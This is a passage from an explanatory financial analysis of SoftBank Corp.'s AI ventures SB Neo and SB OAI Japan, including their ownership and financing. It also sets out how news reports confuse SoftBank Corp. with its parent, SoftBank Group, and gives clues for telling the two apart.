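The carrier could best answer the critics with sales to outside companies. Because it consolidates SB OAI Japan, its payments to the venture cancel out in its consolidated accounts, and only the venture's sales to others add to reported revenue. Reporting those sales separately would help settle the question.

### SB Neo and the "second founding"

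SB Neo plans to open in the year ending March 2028 and rent computing power to large American companies for training and running AI models. Its customers may include hyperscalers, the biggest cloud companies. The two owners plan to expand it in phases towards 10 gigawatts, about 70 times the capacity planned at Sakai, and Miyakawa expects to reach that scale by around 2030.

Miyakawa called the launch "a second founding for our company" and said it could bring profit "on a different order of magnitude". *SoftBank plans AI cloud services in US to tap surging demand* reports, citing people familiar with the plans, that SB Neo could raise the carrier's yearly operating profit to between ¥3 trillion and ¥4 trillion. The carrier's published target, set two months before it announced SB Neo, is ¥1.7 trillion for the year to March 2031. Reaching the larger figure depends on SB Neo, which has not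 opened, finding customers for an enormous amount of computing.

In August, an analyst asked why the carrier has the majority even though the parent has far more business in the United States. Akiyama replied that the carrier took the lead because it is an operating company and wanted to launch a neocloud, and that SB Neo was a chance to expand beyond Japan. He acknowledged that the carrier does not yet have expertise or many assets in the United States and would rely on the parent's.

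It is also uncertain where SB Neo will get the full 10 gigawatts. The parent's 10-gigawatt project is in Ohio, where OpenAI has already leased 8 gigawatts. To reach its goal, SB Neo will need either other sites or a role in supplying OpenAI's share.

### Paying for SB Neo

The carrier cannot pay for such an expansion from its own budget. It has set aside ¥1 trillion for strategic investments in the three years to March 2029, and about ¥700 billion of that ($4.4 billion at ¥160 to the dollar) was still available in May 2026. Lee puts the cost of the whole Ohio project at $500 billion, more than a hundred times as much, although SB Neo would not have to buy everything on the site.

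SoftBank Corp. is considering non-recourse loans for SB Neo, according to its *Summary of Earnings Results Briefing for Q1 FY2026* (2026). 李 reports in *软银Q1营业利润3023亿日元超预期、净利润承压，AI与云业务预计维持30%增长* that SB Neo would add capacity as customers place orders and would give priority to long-term contracts. This is a sensible way to limit the risk, because a signed contract gives lenders some assurance of repayment before SB Neo buys the chips.

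The carrier could still lose whatever it had put into SB Neo. Because SB Neo is a consolidated subsidiary, its loans would normally appear on both the carrier's and the parent's balance sheets, even if neither had guaranteed them.

In connection with the plan, the carrier invested $1 billion in SB Energy between April and June 2026 to prepare for working together in the United States. In July, once SB Neo existed, it agreed to sell the stake for a base price of $1.5 billion. Independent valuations will determine the final price, but Akiyama expected a gain of roughly $500 million and said it might lead the carrier to raise its forecast. The carrier did raise its forecast in November, possibly partly because of this gain.

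The carrier did not name the buyer in its August summary. If an outside investor paid 50% more within months, the price is good evidence of demand for SB Energy. The evidence is weaker if the buyer was the parent or one of its companies, and the sale would then be another transaction that needs a conflict-of-interest review.

### A crowded market

SB Neo will compete with specialist neoclouds such as CoreWeave and Nebius, as well as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Meta is planning to enter the market too. According to CBINEWS's *软银推出SB Neo杀入美国新云市场* (2026), the consultancy McKinsey has warned that neoclouds sell nearly the same product and can set themselves apart only slightly through their hardware. If supply catches up with demand, they would have to compete mainly on price.

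Holger Mueller, an analyst at Constellation Research, is more hopeful. He told CBINEWS that many neoclouds are moving from training AI models to running them, and that SB Neo has a chance to shape such services for businesses. He thought its success would depend on quick access to its customers' data. The carrier has experience connecting AI to business systems in Japan, but its American customers will have their own systems, and many will already have cloud suppliers.

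Miyakawa believes SB Neo has an advantage because it can secure power, mainly from gas-fired plants. This argument was stronger in July, before the parent's November loss on power equipment. A delay or change of plan at the parent's sites could leave SB Neo without the capacity it has promised to customers.

OpenAI is a possible customer. Its business would help SB Neo fill its data centres, but would also make the carrier more dependent on a company that already supplies its main AI service for businesses.

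### Who owns the ventures in the end

The carrier consolidates both ventures, so its accounts make its share of them look larger than it is. A look-through calculation of the parent's interest adds its direct stake in each venture to its share of the carrier's stake. Using the parent's 40.06% of votes as its share of the carrier's profits is a slight simplification, partly because the carrier also pays dividends on a separate class of bond-like shares.

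The carrier owns 51% of C Holdings, which gives it 25.5% of SB OAI Japan. The parent owns the other 49%, which gives it 24.5%. Including its 40.06% stake in the carrier, the parent's total interest in SB OAI Japan is 24.5% + (40.06% × 25.5%), or about 34.7%. Its total interest in SB Neo is 49% + (40.06% × 51%), or about 69.4%.

| | SB OAI Japan | SB Neo |
|---|---|---|
| Carrier's stake | 25.5% | 51% |
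| Parent's stake outside the carrier | 24.5% | 49% |
| OpenAI's stake | 50% | None |
| Parent's look-through share | 34.7% | 69.4% |
| Minority shareholders' look-through share | 15.3% | 30.6% |

In February 2025 an investor asked whether a 25.5% interest in SB OAI Japan was a fair return when the venture would need 1,000 staff, according to SoftBank Corp.'s *Main Q&A at Earnings Investor Briefing for Q3 FY2024* (2025). The carrier replied that it would invest only where the expected returns justified it. Some of the staff were to come from other group companies. Whether the return is fair still depends on how much the venture pays for the carrier's staff. The carrier loses little by lending them if the venture pays their full cost, but otherwise it is subsidising partners who own almost three-quarters of the business.

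Counting the parent's stake of about 13% in OpenAI raises its interest in SB OAI Japan by about 6.5 percentage points, to roughly 41%.

SB Neo would affect the carrier's reported size far more than it would affect the income of the carrier's minority shareholders. If SB Neo earned ¥100 billion after tax, the carrier would include the full amount in its consolidated profit, but ¥49 billion would belong to the parent directly. Of the remaining ¥51 billion, about ¥20.4 billion would belong to the parent through its shares in the carrier and ¥30.6 billion to the carrier's minority shareholders.

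## How news reports mix up the two companies

News reports sometimes credit the carrier with the parent's investments, or the parent with the carrier's profits. A few of these mistakes could lead a reader to buy shares in the wrong company. Several news outlets name both companies correctly, and nobody seems to have measured how common the mistakes are.

### Why it happens

The companies share a name and a logo, which the carrier uses under license from the parent. Headline writers, the companies themselves and their partners often shorten both names to "SoftBank". When SoftBank Corp. and SB OAI Japan (2026) announced the full launch of their security service, Patching as a Service, in July 2026, they called the carrier "SoftBank" in most of the text. A month earlier, when the parent joined them in unveiling the service, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he was excited to work with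 "SoftBank", which could have meant either company or both.

Japanese headlines can identify the parent, SoftBank Group, by adding a G to the name, as in 日本時事新聞's *ソフトバンクG、4〜9月期は純損失7680億円 米国の発電設備の見直しで5972億円の損失* (2026), about the loss the parent reported in November. Without the G, ソフトバンク usually means the carrier, SoftBank Corp. Translators can easily drop the G, and English headlines have no equally familiar marker.

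The prefix "SB" doesn't show which company owns a business either. SB Energy belongs to the parent, SB Intuitions belongs to the carrier, and both companies own part of SB OAI Japan and SB Neo. The parent has most of the American projects, but the carrier wholly owns SB Telecom America, whose team in Sunnyvale, California, works on the Infrinia software, according to SoftBank Corp.

Masayoshi Son adds to the confusion by speaking at events that the carrier hosts or co-hosts. SoftBank Corp.'s *Special Event for Enterprises* (2026) lists the carrier, SB OAI Japan, the parent and OpenAI as hosts of the June 16 presentation of the security service. Son spoke first, to about 200 clients from 150 companies, and Junichi Miyakawa then described the carrier's experience testing the technology. Reports that lead with Son, the most famous speaker, therefore emphasize the parent over the carrier.

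Joint releases cause a subtler problem because they define "The SoftBank Group" inconsistently. In the June announcement, SoftBank Group Corp., SoftBank Corp. and SB OAI Japan (2026) used the phrase for all three companies, but in November 2025 it had covered only the parent and the carrier. The phrase can therefore include SB OAI Japan, which OpenAI half owns, even though it looks almost identical to the parent's legal name, SoftBank Group Corp. Readers can't tell which companies are meant from where a release was published, because SoftBank Group posted the June release on its website and the carrier posted it too.

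### The parent's investment under the carrier's name

In *SoftBank, OpenAI crystalize enterprise AI joint venture*, a February 2025 article for the trade publication RCR Wireless, Sbeglia Nin wrote that AI news kept coming from "SoftBank Corp." She then reported that "the Japanese company" was considering investing up to $25 billion in OpenAI.

The investor was the parent, SoftBank Group. Its *Execution of Follow-on Investment (Second Tranche) in OpenAI* (2026) announced that it had invested another $10 billion through Vision Fund 2 on July 1, 2026, and had borrowed the money the same day. The $25 billion in the 2025 report was also a reason to doubt that the carrier, SoftBank Corp., was the investor. At about ¥150 to the dollar, it was ¥3.75 trillion, or roughly three and a half years of the carrier's operating profit.

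Later in the article, Sbeglia Nin correctly used "SoftBank Corp." for the company that planned to automate 100 million workflows, so the name refers to two different companies within a few paragraphs. Habit may be part of the reason, since the parent was called "SoftBank Corp." until 2015.

### The carrier's earnings call under the parent's name

The opposite mistake appeared in August 2026 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, where 李 attributed SoftBank Corp.'s August 4 earnings call to SoftBank Group (软银集团). The transcript below the article introduces Miyakawa as president and chief executive. SoftBank Corp.'s *Summary of Earnings* lists him and the carrier's chief financial officer, Osamu Akiyama, as the only speakers and gives the same quarterly operating profit of ¥302.3 billion.

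The wrong name also affected the analysis. 李 described Son's move away from telecommunications and towards Arm and OpenAI, and concluded that those two holdings would support SoftBank's valuation in the long term. That conclusion is reasonable for the parent, but the carrier owns neither holding. The carrier's profit for the quarter was ¥150.1 billion, less than half of the parent's ¥347.3 billion.

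李 also named SoftBank Group as one of three companies that would each invest ¥100 billion in a partnership with Seven & i Holdings, which owns the 7-Eleven convenience stores. The investor was SoftBank Corp., the carrier, as it explained in its account of the briefing. Fierce Network's *Cloud, AI revenue jumps 31% in SoftBank Corp's fiscal Q1* covered the same results and avoided the confusion by using the carrier's full name in its headline.

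Databases mislabel each company as the other. AllMind AI, which publishes transcripts of investor calls, filed the carrier's February 2026 briefing as *Q3 2025 SoftBank Group Corp Earnings Call*. It filed the parent's August 2026 call as *Q1 2026 Softbank Corp Earnings Call*, although the first presenter was Yoshimitsu Goto, the parent's chief financial officer. The February page contains two overlapping transcripts. Miyakawa runs "SoftBank Corp." in one and "SoftBank Group Corp." in the other, so a reader who checked only the second would think the page's title was correct.

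A report can also be filed under the right company but name the wrong one in its text. japanir.jp's *Announcement Regarding Simplified Absorption-Type Company Split* (2025) appears under SoftBank Corp.'s name and stock code, but the summary attributes the decision to SoftBank Group Corp. The decision concerned IDC Frontier, a data-centre company that SoftBank Corp. owns.

### SB Neo and the missing percentage point

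The Stack, a technology news site, reported in 2026 that the two companies had split ownership of SB Neo "evenly". In fact, SoftBank Corp. owns 51% and SoftBank Group owns 49%. Readers of the report would not know that SoftBank Corp. has the majority and controls SB Neo.

The Stack also reported Miyakawa as saying that "the company" was making progress towards securing 10 gigawatts of power in the United States. In the joint announcement by SoftBank Corp. and its parent, he credited that progress to "the SoftBank Group". SoftBank Corp. is part of that group, so The Stack's version is not completely wrong, but it suggests that the Japanese phone company is securing the power itself, when the projects belong to the parent.

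Fierce Network's *SoftBank creates neocloud to serve US enterprises* gave the correct shares and quoted Miyakawa's remark in full. SiliconANGLE's *SoftBank unveils plans to enter the US neocloud business with SB Neo* (2026) also gave the correct shares and added that SB Neo would be a consolidated subsidiary of SoftBank Corp.

Reference works can get ownership wrong too. The summary table in a popular online encyclopedia's article on SoftBank Group listed its stake in SoftBank Corp. as 50%, when the true figure is about 40%.

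### Who sells the security service

The Associated Press's June 2026 report on Patching as a Service is a harder case. In the version ABC News published as *Japan's tech business SoftBank rolls out OpenAI 'patches' against cyberattacks* (2026), the AP reported that SoftBank Group Corp. was launching the service. It did not mention the carrier, SoftBank Corp.

The AP had grounds for naming SoftBank Group, since the company helped announce the service and Son presented it. But according to the joint release, customers would get the service through SB OAI Japan, while SoftBank Corp. would approach eligible companies and take their applications, so SoftBank Group is not the seller. When the service fully launched on July 14, SoftBank Corp. and SB OAI Japan issued the release without SoftBank Group and planned to staff the service themselves.

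The AP may have read "The SoftBank Group" in the release as the parent's name. Its report described SB OAI Japan as a 50:50 venture between "SoftBank" and OpenAI but did not connect it with the sale of the new service.

Jiji Press' *SoftBank Launches New Joint Venture with OpenAI* (2025) had handled the same three parties more clearly. Its headline is ambiguous, but its first sentence identifies "telecommunications carrier SoftBank Corp.", its parent SoftBank Group Corp. and OpenAI, and the next explains how the three divide the ownership. SoftBank Corp. (2025) also reported the venture's launch when it announced its results that day.

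### Two results in two days

The confusion mattered most on November 9 and 10, 2026. SoftBank Corp., the carrier, reported a record half-year net profit of ¥364.5 billion on November 9, up 4.5%, according to ケータイ Watch, and its parent, SoftBank Group, reported a half-year loss of ¥768.0 billion the next day.

Cailianshe's *软银上调全年盈利预测 上半年收入和营业利润双双创下历史新高* (2026), a Chinese report on the carrier's results, gives the details of its new forecast for the year to March 2027:

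| | Old forecast | New forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | ¥7.5 trillion | ¥7.9 trillion |
| Operating profit | ¥1.10 trillion | ¥1.16 trillion |
| Net profit for the carrier's shareholders | ¥560 billion | ¥610 billion |

Part of the increase in net profit came from selling preferred equity in the parent's subsidiary Energy Global. The carrier's total net profit, including the share belonging to outside investors in its subsidiaries, fell by 5.5% because taxes rose and a one-time tax benefit from the year before did not recur.

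Cailianshe reported the correct figures but attributed SoftBank Corp.'s results to SoftBank Group. The financial portal Eastmoney republished the article with a chart of SoftBank Group's stock (9984) above it. A reader who clicked on the chart and bought those shares because of the higher forecast would have invested in SoftBank Group, which announced the ¥768.0 billion loss a day later.

Some English-language headlines used plain "SoftBank" for both companies. EconoTimes and News On Japan used it when reporting the parent's loss, while Telecompaper had used it earlier for the carrier's growth. Someone who saw only the headlines might have thought that a single company had suddenly gone from growth to loss. The headline of Kageyama's (2026) AP report, *Japanese investor SoftBank Group sinks into losses as company's AI hopes falter*, avoided this confusion by naming the parent and describing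 it as an investor.

The two results are compatible because the parent's accounts include the carrier's. The parent's half-year sales were ¥4.24 trillion, according to 钛媒体's *软银集团上半财年净亏损7680亿日元，去年同期盈利2.92万亿日元* (2026), and the carrier's ¥3.80 trillion is about 90% of that. Adding the two figures would count the carrier's sales twice.

The carrier's profit reduced the parent's loss. The parent's share of the carrier's ¥364.5 billion half-year profit is about 40%, or ¥146 billion, and without it the parent would have lost roughly ¥914 billion. Both estimates are too high if the carrier's profit already included the gain on Energy Global, because the parent controls Energy Global and would not normally count the carrier's sale of a stake in it as profit.

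### How to tell which company a report means

Four clues usually identify the company, though each can mislead when used alone.

| Clue | The parent | The carrier | Where it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock code | 9984 | 9434 | A website may attach the wrong chart |
| Executive quoted | Yoshimitsu Goto | Junichi Miyakawa, Osamu Akiyama | Son speaks at events for both |
| Issuer of the release | SoftBank Group Corp. | SoftBank Corp. | Joint releases name both |
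| Owner of the subsidiary | Arm, SB Energy | SB Intuitions, PayPay, LY Corporation | Both own part of SB OAI Japan and SB Neo |

A stock code is the quickest way to tell which company a report is about. dpa-AFX's *SoftBank Group Posts Loss In H1; Net Sales Up 13.3%* (2026) puts the parent's code, "9984.T", directly after the company's name. If there is no code, the next best clue is the name of an executive other than Son. For a joint project, the reader also has to find out who owns the venture and who sells its product, as with the security service.

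When details in a news report conflict, comparing its figures with the companies' own releases can show which company it is about. The name and chart in the Cailianshe article suggested the parent, SoftBank Group, but the profit and date matched the results of the carrier, SoftBank Corp.

Telecompaper's November headline reported a 37% jump in SoftBank's cloud and AI revenue and an 11.7% rise in "first-half group sales". These figures are for the carrier, SoftBank Corp., although the word "group" seems to point to the parent, SoftBank Group. Here, "group sales" means the combined sales of the carrier and its own subsidiaries. Telecompaper's opening summary has no stock code, quotes no executive and names no subsidiary, so readers have to identify the company from its results. The summary puts revenue at ¥3.80 trillion and operating profit at ¥642.1 billion, the figures the carrier released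 on November 9. The parent's sales were ¥4.24 trillion, up 13.3%.
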